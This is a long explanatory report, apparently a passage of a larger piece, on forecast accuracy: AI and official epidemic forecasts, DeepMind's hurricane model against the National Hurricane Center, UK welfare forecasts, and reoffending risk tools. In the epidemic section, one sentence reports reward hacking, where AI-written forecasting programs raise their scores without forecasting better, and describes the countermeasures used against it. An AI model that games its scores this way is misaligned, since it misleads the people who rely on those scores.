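The two forecasts were equally good where the data were barely revised, and ERA's lead was largest where the live figures later needed the most correction. The nine cases with the largest corrections in number of patients, out of 1,430, produced 20% of the lead. In those nine, the ensemble's mean WIS was 189 and ERA's was 88. One forecast date, 28 December 2024, produced 28% of the lead. Reports are especially likely to be late around holidays.

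Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the gain, but the table alone does not quite prove this. The weeks with the largest corrections may also have been the hardest to forecast, and a better model could have gained most then. ERA was also 8% ahead in the group where figures changed by only 1% to 5%, which is a lot for such small corrections. The re-analysis only sorted existing forecasts, and rerunning ERA on the figures available each week would settle the matter. Leakage is still the most likely explanation, because the lead also disappears (1.01) when the forecasts are sorted by the number of patients added or removed instead of the percentage.

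Bracher and Funk call it impressive that ERA, even without the 11% gain, matched an ensemble that draws on dozens of expert teams. But they write that retrospective studies using the hubs' archives regularly fail to reconstruct the data that forecasters had at the time, and that many mention their use of corrected data only as a limitation. The effect of using corrected data can be as large as the differences between good models, as Delphi's rerun on corrected figures showed.

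### The live winter of 2025–26

Google had meanwhile begun submitting forecasts before the outcomes were known, so it had to work from the same incomplete data as other forecasters. Google Research (2026) describes weekly flu forecasts for every state from November 2025. Late that year, the company also joined CDC's COVID-19 hub and a new RSV hub.

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that the system "consistently matched or outperformed" the hub ensembles for all three diseases, including RSV, for which there was little past data. Since the first test, the system had changed from choosing one program each time to combining many AI-written programs into its own ensemble. The researchers also worked on reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing the task better. In experiments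 on past data, scoring programs on a logarithmic scale prevented it, and an automated judge checked that programs used the scientific theory they were supposed to.

Bracher and Funk accept the live result and see no conflict with their re-analysis, because the method had changed and models' relative performance can vary greatly from season to season. They say the system topped the leaderboard for all three diseases. Google Research, writing in April 2026, put it "at or near the top" for flu and COVID-19, and said the claim for RSV rested on internal analysis because RSV had no public leaderboard. The safest reading is that the system was at least as good as the official ensembles over one winter.

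Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs the public leaderboards. He is also a consultant to Google's project and a co-author of the Martinson paper. These ties would be a serious weakness if readers had to trust his scoring, but they can check the forecasts themselves because Google sent them to CDC's hub in advance. A February chart from CDC (2026) lists Google's entry among the submitted flu models.

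The AI and official forecasts in the chart probably overlap. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) reports that the ensemble drew on 37 forecasts from 29 groups that week, and Google's were probably among them. One forecast in 37 moves a median only slightly, so this would hardly affect the comparison. It would, however, let CDC benefit from Google's system without having to choose it over the others.

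One good winter is limited evidence that the system will stay ahead. Hines and colleagues found that no type of model was consistently the most accurate over ten flu seasons. Doing well on three diseases is more convincing than on one, but all three forecasts came from the same winter and the same team. Matching the ensemble also doesn't solve the ensemble's trouble with rapid changes in admissions, which CDC was still reporting in February.

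### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasting offers a second live test of AI, with a much longer history of official scoring. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each active storm, predicting the position of its centre and its maximum wind speed at eight points from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, analysts reconstruct each storm's path and strength as a smoothed "best track" and score the forecasts against it.

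Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain how the NHC does this. The error in a track forecast is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The NHC compares this with the error of a baseline called CLIPER5, which uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the state of the atmosphere. The result is the forecast's skill:

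$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_{\text{baseline}} - e_{\text{forecast}}}{e_{\text{baseline}}}$$

In the Atlantic in 2025, the National Hurricane Center's 12-hour track forecasts had an average error of 20 nautical miles (37 km). That was 52% lower than the baseline's error, which must therefore have been about 42 nautical miles. At 48 and 60 hours, the center's average error was 72% lower than the baseline's.

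The NHC's rules guard against the kind of leakage that affected Google's COVID-19 test. The NHC can run CLIPER5 on each storm's live position and motion, or on the corrected best track. The best-track version has substantially lower errors, so the NHC uses the live version when it scores its own forecasts. A weather model's forecast also counts only if it was ready in time. For example, the noon run of the main US global model finishes about an hour after the NHC publishes its forecast, so analysts use an earlier run and shift it to match the storm's latest position.

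Under these rules, Google DeepMind's AI model slightly beat the NHC's official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead in 2025. The official forecasts beat the other models, including the model blends that forecasters had long relied on. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model did especially well from two to five days ahead. The model missed the start of the Atlantic season, so the comparison leaves out the first two storms.

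The lead of DeepMind's hurricane model seems to have grown in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that DeepMind's track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September were more accurate than the National Hurricane Center's (NHC), by as much as 30% at five days. The NHC's average five-day error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 162 nautical miles (300 km), so a 30% improvement would cut it by about 90 km.

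The 30% is the largest gap at any lead time, and it covers only part of a season. It also probably reflects Pacific storms more than Atlantic ones. The first Atlantic hurricane of 2026 did not form until October, as Meszaros reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), while a strong El Niño produced a record number in the Pacific. Conventional models first predicted that the Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, would hit southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle. One storm is weak evidence, but the forecast was public beforehand.

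These live results look less dramatic than DeepMind's own headline result. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced a *Nature* paper that August, reporting that the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. That test used storms from 2023 and 2024 and, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, from 2025 as well. It compared the model with leading weather models. The NHC's official forecast is harder to beat because human forecasters blend many models, which have included AI models since June 2025.

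AI has had more trouble forecasting storms' strength than their tracks. Up to September 2026, DeepMind's model was only level with the NHC on intensity, and an NHC method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than either. For Isaias, DeepMind's intensity forecasts were worse than the NHC's. The AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted tracks well in 2025, but on intensity it did worse than a simple estimate based on past storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models tend to underestimate how strong storms will become. Local 10 reports that the European Centre's correction cut the error to a third when tested on 2025 storms, but it has not yet been shown to work over a live season.

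Average error also doesn't measure consistency, which matters to people deciding whether to evacuate. A forecast that jumps from one coastline to another every six hours is hard to act on, even if it is more accurate on average. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, had the lowest track errors overall but swung back and forth before settling on an eastward trend. The NHC's forecasts moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. According to Local 10, the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, which may explain part of its gap with DeepMind.

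The NHC responded in 2026 by adding DeepMind's model to some of the blends of models its forecasters consult, its operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). He warned that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Forecasters decide which models suit a given storm and check live aircraft and satellite data to see what the storm is doing.

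### Why these tests are possible

Hurricane forecasters, like epidemic forecasters, can check their forecasts quickly and often. They can check a five-day forecast within a week, and in 2025 the NHC issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic. However, these covered only 13 named storms, and errors for the same storm tend to be similar. The 1,430 state-weeks in Google's COVID-19 test likewise came from one winter, so both samples provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

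All the forecasters also predict the same targets. Hub teams submit forecasts at the same quantile levels for the same states and dates, and hurricane models predict the same storm's position at the same hours. If Google had chosen its own targets, perhaps only the states or storms where its models did well, no one could have fairly compared its record with the official one.

Open archives let outsiders check the results. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page has the error of every official Atlantic forecast since 1970 available to download. Bracher and Funk could diagnose the COVID-19 result because the figures hospitals first reported were still available and Google shared its forecasts. This access matters more because the people who score forecasts often work with the people who develop them. DeepMind's *Nature* paper lists Franklin as a co-author, along with John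 Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who wrote the NHC's official evaluation with two colleagues. DeepMind presumably wanted them for their expertise, but it is better that readers can check the scores themselves.

AI models also change so quickly that a good record may belong to a version no longer in use. Google revised its epidemic system between the retrospective test and the live one. DeepMind put an updated weather model into service in October 2025, before the hurricane season ended, and by September 2026 it was showing forecasts from a newer experimental one. Lowry told Meszaros that AI models improve within months or even weeks, while traditional models change at most once a year. An agency therefore has to keep scoring each new version live, as the NHC and the hubs do.

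## How well have governments predicted demand for welfare and social services?

Forecasts of benefit spending have a much shorter record to judge than hurricane forecasts, because each is checked against a single figure a year or more later, rather than within five days. The UK government expected to spend £333.7 billion on social security in 2025–26, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Guidance and methodology*, and the part spent in Great Britain made up 23.6% of all government spending. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs most of the country's benefits and builds the forecasts. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) supplies the economic assumptions, challenges the results and, as the law requires, later reports on the errors.

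### How a benefit forecast is built

Spending on a benefit in year *t* is the caseload *C*, the number of people receiving it, multiplied by the average award *A*:

$$\text{spending}_t = C_t \times A_t$$

The average award depends mainly on how much the government raises payments each April. Most working-age benefits rise with consumer price inflation in the previous September. The state pension rises by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. A forecaster working in March therefore knows the increase for the year about to start, but has to predict inflation and earnings for every year after that.

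The caseload is harder to predict. Personal independence payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a disability and paid an average of £6,900 per recipient in 2023–24, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Welfare spending disability benefits*. DWP forecasts how many people will claim it, how many claims will succeed and how many recipients will leave, as the minister Stephen Timms explained in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment and Universal Credit* (2025). For a benefit that works this way, the caseload is

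$$C_t = (1-x)\,C_{t-1} + N\,(1-d)\,p$$

where *x* is the share of recipients who leave during the year, *N* the number of new claims, *d* the share of claimants who drop out before a decision and *p* the share of decisions that approve the claim.

Small changes in these rates add up. Suppose a benefit has a million recipients and 400,000 new claims a year. A quarter of claimants drop out, officials approve half of the rest, and a tenth of existing recipients leave each year. About 150,000 people join annually, and after five years the caseload is 1.20 million. Now suppose the dropout rate falls to 15% and the approval rate rises to 60%. With the same number of claims, 204,000 people join each year, and after five years the caseload is 1.43 million. A forecast based on the old rates would be about 16% too low, even if it predicted the number of claims exactly.

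DWP assumes that recent trends will continue unless its analysts decide otherwise, and that government policy will not change. It aims for a forecast that is equally likely to be too high or too low. Some of the forecasting is simple demography. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Approaches to modelling PIP and DLA spending on working age adults* reports that the number of 69-year-olds receiving PIP rose from 3,700 in May 2017 to 57,000 a year later, probably because the first people to qualify for the benefit were reaching that age. OBR could expect a similar rise among 70-year-olds the following year.

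Links between the economy and benefit claims are less dependable. Recent rises in unemployment, as measured by the UK's main labour market survey, did not immediately increase the number of people on universal credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The OBR is investigating with DWP whether a delay or a difference in definitions explains this.

### What went wrong in the forecasts for 2024–25

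In June 2026, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) compared three of its earlier forecasts of UK welfare spending in 2024–25 with the actual total of £314.8 billion. It also broke down most of the errors by cause.

| When OBR made the prediction | Predicted (£bn) | Actual minus predicted (£bn) | Due to the economy | Due to later policy | Unexplained by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (scenario) | 269.7 | +45.1 | – | – | – |
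| March 2023 | 307.0 | +7.8 | +5.5 | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| March 2024 | 315.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −1.3 | +1.0 |

The OBR's March 2023 forecast was 2.5% too low. About 70% of the error arose because inflation and earnings grew faster than expected, which raised awards. New policies explain very little of it.

The OBR does not categorise caseload errors separately. If a weak economy pushes more people onto benefits, the cost counts as economic. Other caseload errors fall into the unexplained £1.9 billion, along with any faults in the models or in the assumed awards. These errors can offset one another, so a small unexplained total doesn't prove that the OBR predicted each benefit's caseload accurately.

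The March 2024 forecast was almost exactly right, partly because policy changes after March saved £1.3 billion. Without those changes, it would have been about £1 billion too low, still an error of only 0.3%. Forecasting just before the year begins is easy, because the government has already announced the new rates and most of the year's recipients are already claiming benefits. Multiplying last year's caseload by the new rates would probably have come close too.

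Forecasting five years ahead was much harder. In July 2020, early in the pandemic, OBR published a central scenario in place of an official forecast, and welfare spending turned out 17% higher. The scenario did not include the inflation that followed the pandemic or the energy price shock after Russia invaded Ukraine. Total government borrowing was £152 billion, against £116 billion in the scenario. That gap was fairly small only because two much larger errors mostly offset each other, as in CDC's winter outlook: spending was £216 billion higher than projected, and tax receipts were £180 billion higher.

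Welfare was a small part of the government's forecasting error that year. Borrowing was £66 billion above the March 2023 forecast and £65 billion above the March 2024 one. The March 2023 forecast of total spending was £101 billion too low, and welfare accounted for under £8 billion of that. Higher debt interest and new money for departments added much more. *Chart of the week OBR forecast evaluation*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, attributes the March 2024 borrowing error mainly to policy changes, which added £25 billion, and to errors in forecasting tax and spending themselves, which added £41 billion. Economic surprises nearly cancelled each other out. The OBR's equivalent forecasting error on welfare was £1 billion.

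The inflation error was partly a shock to energy prices and partly a modelling mistake. OBR takes its energy prices from financial markets, and gas prices in 2022–23 were five times what markets had implied in March 2021. But OBR also had to judge how far energy costs would push up other prices and wages. In March 2022 it assumed that these knock-on effects would add 25% to the direct effect on inflation, but later concluded that the figure was closer to 50%. Employers were short of workers, so staff could bargain for pay rises that made up for some of the inflation. By 2023–24 gas prices had fallen to about half of what OBR had assumed in March 2023, but inflation was still higher than it had forecast. OBR has since changed its inflation and wage equations.

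### Incapacity and disability benefits

Benefits for people in poor health have repeatedly cost more than the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expected, mainly because caseloads were higher than forecast. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) began to replace an older disability benefit in 2013, and the OBR's *Welfare trends report* (2019) acknowledges "systematic under-forecasting" of both benefits from then on. One cause, visible early, was that a larger share of new PIP claims succeeded than expected, according to the OBR's *Reforms of incapacity and disability benefits*, and the OBR raised its assumed success rates in response. Forecasters had no past data on the new test, so they had to guess how assessors would apply it.

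A central forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, so it should be revised up about as often as down. The OBR has revised disability spending up in most of its forecasts, although in November 2023 it lowered its estimate of caseload growth. A decade of mostly upward revisions is evidence that the forecasts were not central, even if they were meant to be.

Incapacity benefits, which replace the income of people whose ill health makes it difficult to work, followed a similar course. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Welfare trends report* (2024) describes "large upward revisions" to the forecasts since March 2022. The share of working-age people receiving these benefits fell from a peak of 7.6% in 2002–03 to 4.9% in 2017–18, then rose to 7.0% in 2023–24. The figures under universal credit include some claimants' partners whom the earlier system left out, which makes the recent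 rise look somewhat larger than it was.

The OBR found that the number of people joining these benefits each year rose by about 270,000 between 2018–19 and 2022–23. Only 72,000 of that increase came from more claims. Another 129,000 came from fewer claimants dropping out before a decision, and 70,000 from a higher approval rate. A forecast based only on the nation's health and the number of applications would have missed almost three-quarters of the increase.

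OBR is less sure why these rates changed. Unlike the previous benefit, universal credit lets people do some work while they wait for an assessment without ending their claim. During the pandemic DWP relaxed its checks on doctors' notes and then kept the new process. In 2017 the government cut payments for people judged to have a less severe condition, which gave claimants more reason to seek the higher category. Nearly all of the later rise in approvals was in that category. Claimants may also have been more ill, but OBR could not test this properly because DWP had no data on the main health condition of people claiming through universal credit.

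Several of these are changes in how officials run the system, which OBR's way of sorting its errors handles poorly. When ministers announce a policy, OBR estimates its cost and can later separate the policy's effect from its own mistakes. It doesn't do this for changes to the guidance that assessors follow, because on paper they have no direct cost. Yet these changes appear to have altered both dropout and approval rates. Their effects would presumably end up in the unexplained remainder and look like poor modelling.

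The government can also reduce the caseload, at least for a time. Between 2011–12 and 2014–15, officials reassessed 1.3 million people on the old incapacity benefit and found 250,000 of them fit for work. The OBR found no other change that had clearly led people to leave these benefits faster, and the evidence on employment programmes was inconclusive. Any five-year forecast therefore depends on how many reassessments ministers will order and how many contractors will complete.

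OBR based its 2024 forecast mainly on a microsimulation, a program that follows many individual claimants through the system. It trained the model on data from 2022–23, a narrower base than this history suggests the model needed. That year followed the pandemic and coincided with a sharp rise in living costs. OBR warned that the forecast could prove too pessimistic or too optimistic. Flu forecasters had the same difficulty when they trained models on past winters and then faced a larger one.

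OBR also assumed that growth would slow. Its March 2024 forecast put the share of working-age people on incapacity benefits at 7.9% in 2028–29, with slower growth from 2026–27 as household incomes recovered. The forecast in use in 2026 still shows growth slowing sharply towards the end of the period, and OBR has said it will review the evidence for that. It is too early to check either prediction, but there is reason to doubt the slowdown, because OBR has revised its forecasts up for years while the slowdown has remained a few years away.

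Published figures can also contain plain mistakes. In November 2023, a table from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) overstated spending on health and disability benefits for working-age adults by an average of £5.2 billion a year and understated spending on pensioners by the same amount, according to the OBR's *Health and disability benefits supplementary release*. The total was unaffected, but anyone who had used the table to check the forecast for working-age people would have misjudged its accuracy.

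### Forecasting fraud and error

Some benefit money goes to people who are not entitled to it, and the OBR also has to forecast how much. DWP estimates the amount by reviewing a random sample of cases in detail, with 13,000 reviewed for 2025–26. Because the sample is random, DWP can estimate the fraud it never catches, which insurers struggle to do when they investigate only suspicious claims. The estimates are imprecise, though. The 95% interval spans about two percentage points for universal credit and about five for self-employed claimants.

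Across all benefits, overpayments rose from 3.1% of spending in 2019–20 to 4.3% in the following two years, then fell to 3.2% in 2025–26. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Welfare trends report* (2026) attributes the whole change to universal credit, where the rate rose from 9.4% to 14.7% and then fell to 8.5%. DWP classes about four-fifths of those overpayments as fraud, meaning it has evidence of intent or suspects it, and the rest as honest mistakes by claimants or officials.

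The rise came mostly from people who joined universal credit in the first year of the pandemic. In 2020–21, 25.8% of spending on this group was overpaid, against 9.8% for people already on the benefit. DWP had suspended many of its usual checks so that it could pay large numbers of new claimants quickly. More of the new claimants were also self-employed, a group with much higher rates of fraud and error. By 2025–26 the overpayment rate had fallen by two-thirds for the pandemic group and by less than a sixth for everyone else. DWP restored the checks and expanded its staff working on fraud and error from 4,700 to 15,000.

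The OBR thinks these two steps very likely explain most of the fall, but can't prove it. People may also have been more willing to cheat during the pandemic. The comparison between groups is strong evidence against a general decline in honesty, because such a decline should also have raised the rate among existing claimants. It is weaker evidence about what the extra staff achieved, because DWP hired them while restoring the checks.

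OBR had meanwhile built the general decline into its forecasts, assuming that the underlying tendency to commit fraud in universal credit would grow by 5% a year. It cited evidence that fraud was rising across society and that people were sharing methods on social media. This assumption alone would raise fraud by about a third over the six years to 2030–31. OBR partly offset it with expected improvements in DWP's routine work, then subtracted the savings it expected from new measures. It had mistaken a spike in one group of claimants for a trend among all of them, and in 2026 it dropped both the rising tendency and the routine improvements and assumed no underlying trend.

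The remaining forecast depends heavily on DWP's plans. In March 2026 OBR expected the universal credit overpayment rate to fall to 7.5% by 2028–29. A small part of the fall comes from a changing mix of claimants, because people who are not expected to look for work have lower overpayment rates. Most comes from enforcement, mainly a programme of reviewing the riskiest cases. DWP expects this programme to save £3.2 billion a year by 2030–31, up from about £0.2 billion in 2024–25. All the extra staff are already in post, so the forecast assumes that the same number of people will save about 16 times as much once the programme matures. OBR says it will monitor the results, and the annual sample should show within a few years whether the savings are real.

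The recorded welfare spending against which forecasts are judged is also provisional. DWP made £6.2 billion of universal credit overpayments in 2024–25, identified £1.4 billion that year and recovered £0.5 billion. The national accounts record identified overpayments as if the government will recover them in full, and correct this only when DWP gives up on the debt, which may take decades. About a quarter of these debts will probably never be repaid. The OBR estimates that the accounts therefore understate borrowing by around £0.5 billion a year.

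### Why a person is harder to predict than a total

An agency can forecast its caseload well without knowing who will be in it. Suppose each of a million people has a 5% chance of claiming a benefit next year, independently of the others. The expected number of claimants is 50,000, and 95% of the time the actual number will be within about 430 of that, an error of less than 1%. But the best forecast for any one person is 5%, which is of little use to a caseworker. To predict individual claims better, the agency needs information that distinguishes people who will claim from those who won't.

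If a change in the rules raises everyone's chance to 6%, the total rises by 10,000, more than 20 times the usual margin of error, even though each person's forecast is off by only one percentage point. As in the epidemic ensembles, errors cancel out only when they differ, which is why OBR's forecasts failed on inflation, approval rates and policy. Forecasts for individuals fail mainly because the available data are a poor guide to how one person's life will differ from another's.

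*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which measured how little researchers could predict about families' lives. The challenge drew on a study that had followed 4,242 families in large American cities since their children's birth. The 160 teams that entered, many using machine learning, tried to predict six outcomes for the children at age 15 and their families, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent lost a job. They received almost 13,000 variables collected up to age nine, along with the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. The organisers withheld the other outcomes to score the predictions, so that teams could not use them to build their models.

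The organisers scored each entry by how far it reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for every family:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is a family's outcome, *ŷ* is the team's prediction and *ȳ* is the average among the families whose outcomes the teams had seen. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing that average for every family, and 1 means they were perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the errors are squared, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than with that guess, and a score of 0.05 means it was less than 3% smaller.

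The winning entries had thousands more variables than a simple four-variable baseline but beat it only slightly. The baseline used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The teams' predictions also resembled one another more than any of them resembled the actual outcomes, so combining them could not have helped much.

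The challenge doesn't prove that these outcomes are unpredictable in principle. About 4,000 families is a small sample for 13,000 variables, and a government with tax, school and health records for millions of people might do better. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 40 of the families and concludes that unpredictability should be expected in many such tasks, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Important events may happen after the data end, or may be things no survey asks about.

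### Tools that agencies built

English councils keep unusually detailed records on the children they work with, so child protection is a good test of whether better data solve the problem. *Machine learning in children's services* (2020) reports on models that What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, built with four councils to predict outcomes such as whether a child's case would become more serious. None of the models reached the minimum accuracy the researchers had set in advance, an average precision of 65%. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly, averaged over the possible cut-offs for flagging a case.

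On average, six in ten of the children the models flagged did not go on to have the outcome, and the models missed four in five of those who did. In a council where 100 children will have the outcome, a model with these average results would flag about 50 children, 20 of them correctly, and miss 80 of the 100. Being right about 40% of flagged children is well above chance for a rare outcome. But a social worker who relied on the list would overlook most of the children in danger and visit many families unnecessarily. Trials that give social workers these scores need to be judged separately, because even a weak forecast can add to what a social worker already knows.

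Employment services have used similar scores to decide who should get help finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the best-documented systems. It rated people's prospects as high if they had more than a 66% chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months, and low if they had less than a 25% chance of working 180 days within two years. The employment service planned to concentrate its most expensive support on everyone in between.

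The service reported that 80% to 85% of its predictions were correct. This figure measures something different from those for the children's services models, so it does not show that the service's predictions were better. If only 15% of a group will find lasting work, predicting that none of them will is correct 85% of the time but identifies none of the people who will. The useful comparison would be with a baseline that uses only a person's age, education and time out of work. The reported accuracy also does not show whether the people with low prospects would have benefited from the support that the plan directed elsewhere.

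The longest record comes from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which scores each pupil in the sixth to ninth grades on how likely they are to finish high school on time, so that schools can help those at risk. Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe (2023) studied nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* and found that the scores accurately ranked pupils by their risk of dropping out.

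Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the system helped pupils graduate by comparing those whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a high-risk label. These pupils were almost identical apart from the label, so any difference in their graduation rates probably came from what schools did with it. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

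Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could target help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts, without scoring individual pupils. A pupil's risk of dropping out there depends heavily on their school and district, because poorer and richer children largely go to different ones. They argue this would hold even if individual predictions were highly accurate and effective help were available. With this approach, the state would forecast how many pupils at each school will not graduate, which it can check every summer.

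## How well do risk tools predict who will reoffend?

Prison and probation services must make decisions about individuals, so they can't target whole places as Wisconsin could target schools. Official checks of their risk tools show that the scores rank people fairly well by their risk of reoffending. The predicted probabilities are less reliable, especially for rare crimes, and the errors differ between racial groups.

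### How a tool turns a record into a score

To build a risk tool, analysts take a past group of offenders, list what officials knew about each person at the time, and find out who was later arrested or convicted again. They then use a statistical model to estimate how strongly each fact is associated with reoffending. Facts that cannot change during a sentence, such as sex and criminal record, are called static factors, while those that can, such as drug use, housing, work and attitudes, are called dynamic factors.

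His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), which covers England and Wales, uses eight such tools. The main one for reoffending of any kind is OGRS3, the third version of the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. It uses only static factors, so staff can score everyone. Tools with dynamic factors need a long structured assessment, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which staff complete for only some offenders.

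PATTERN, the risk tool for US federal prisons, uses both kinds of factor. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) includes the tool's full scoring guide. The table applies it to an example prisoner, a 28-year-old man with a fairly long record, no history of violence or escape, and no trouble in prison. It shows his score for general reoffending on arrival and after he has finished school, drug treatment and several courses.

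| Item | On arrival | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 26 to 29 | 28 | 28 |
| 7 to 9 criminal history points | 24 | 24 |
| High school qualification | 0 | −2 |
| Residential drug treatment | 0 | −4 |
| Four to ten programmes completed | 0 | −9 |
| Total | 52 (medium risk) | 37 (low risk) |

Turning 30 would take another seven points off his score, almost half as much as everything he did in prison took off. Age also accounts for about a third of the average fall in men's general scores between their first and last assessments.

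The drop from medium to low matters because eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programmes, and those at minimum or low risk can earn 15. To earn the 15 days, the man must also be at minimum or low risk on a separate PATTERN tool for violent crime, where the same changes would take him from 25 points (medium) to 18 (low).

HMPPS uses its scores to choose rehabilitation programmes and set the level of supervision. From 2014 until it reunified the probation service in 2021, it also used one score to divide offenders between the public service and contracted companies. Staff combine the scores with their own judgement. HM Inspectorate of Probation considers modern tools better than professional judgement alone at predicting sexual reoffending. American courts use similar tools for bail decisions, including the Public Safety Assessment, which researchers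 have tested in a randomised trial.

### Predicted and actual reoffending in England and Wales

For the Ministry of Justice, Craik and colleagues followed 81,258 people who started a community sentence or left prison on licence in the second half of 2018. They compared each tool's predictions with the offences people committed over the next two years, counting only those that had led to a conviction or caution by November 2022. They measured how well each tool ranked people by risk using the C-index, which is interpreted like an AUC but allows for people who leave the study early, for example because they return to prison for a different offence.

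| What the tool predicts | Predicted | Actual | Ministry's verdict on calibration | Ministry's verdict on ranking (C-index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence (OGRS3) | 50.3% | 46.5% | Well calibrated | Good (0.736) |
| Any non-sexual violence (OVP1) | 36.9% | 36.7% | Well calibrated | Acceptable |
| Serious non-sexual violence | 1.63% | 1.68% | Well calibrated | Good (0.761) |
| All serious offences (RSR) | 1.76% | 2.19% | Small miscalibration | Good (0.752) |
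| Contact sexual offences (OSP/C) | 1.05% | 2.16% | Very large miscalibration | Acceptable (0.676) |
| Indecent images of children (OSP/I) | 0.84% | 1.50% | Large miscalibration | Excellent (0.857) |

The two sexual offending tools cover only men with a previous sexual offence, and OVP1 covers only people with a full OASys assessment.

Whether a tool is judged well calibrated depends on how far the odds of reoffending differ from the prediction, so a small gap counts for more when the crime is rare. OGRS3 predicted about 3,000 more reoffenders than there were among the 77,870 people it scored, but the ministry still calls it well calibrated. OSP/C, the tool for contact sexual offences, implied about 62 reoffenders among 5,921 men, and 128 reoffended. A service planning its caseload would care more about the OGRS3 error, while an officer judging how dangerous one man is would care more about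 the OSP/C error.

The pandemic may explain part of OGRS3's over-prediction. Craik and colleagues chose people from 2018 to avoid its effects, but the two-year follow-up for people from late 2018 ended in late 2020, after lockdowns and court delays had begun. The tool still sorted people well. Craik and colleagues found actual reoffending rates of 13%, 32%, 56%, 79% and 90% from its lowest to its highest risk band.

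Adding dynamic factors improved the ranking only a little. Among people with a full OASys assessment, a newer tool that includes them scored 0.717 for general reoffending, compared with 0.711 for OGRS3. For serious violence, the score rose from 0.737 to 0.751. Similarly, in the Fragile Families Challenge, thousands of extra variables added little to a simple baseline. A detailed assessment may still be worth the time because it can show staff what help someone needs.

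Knowing how long someone has already gone without reoffending matters much more. Craik and colleagues also tested the tools on everyone under supervision on 30 June 2018, many of whom had already spent months in the community. OGRS3 does not account for that time, and it over-predicted reoffending by 13 to 17 percentage points in its medium, high and very high bands. Ministry analysts had developed a successor that does, OGRS4, but HMPPS never introduced it because of pressure on resources. OGRS4 was no better for people just starting supervision, which is when staff normally calculate the score, so keeping OGRS3 does most harm if staff use it to reassess people partway through a sentence.

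Serious reoffending is rare, which limits what even a good ranking can achieve. The Risk of Serious Recidivism score (RSR) adds up the separate risks of serious violence, contact sexual offences and indecent images offences. HMPPS puts people scoring below 3% in its lowest band, which held 83% of those scored. Craik and colleagues' figures imply that this band contained about 56% of those who went on to commit a proven serious offence. Of those scoring 6.9% or more, 10.9% committed a proven serious offence within two years. The score can direct extra supervision to people at several times the usual risk, but most of those who go on to commit a serious offence will not be among them.

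The errors also differed between groups. For Black people, the score predicted a serious reoffending rate of about 1.8%, but the actual rate was 3.2%. The serious violence tool predicted a rate of about 0.85% for women, but the actual rate was 0.57%.

### Why the contact sexual offending tool failed

In the ministry's companion study, *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*, Emeagi, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) blamed changes in sexual crime. Analysts had built OSP/C on data from the early 2000s, when a contact offence meant rape, sexual assault or similar acts in person. Parliament then created new offences such as inciting a child to sexual activity and, in 2015, sexual communication with a child. Many of these happen online, without the offender touching the victim. HMPPS guidance still told staff to count them as contact offences, so the tool had to predict crimes that were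 absent from the data used to build it.

OSP/C ranked men well by their risk of contact offences against adults, with a C-index of 0.784. Its C-index was 0.666 for direct contact offences against children and 0.596 for the newer indirect offences, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Men's past offences mostly predicted further offences of the same kind. For example, men with a history of offences against adults had a lower risk of indirect offences against children.

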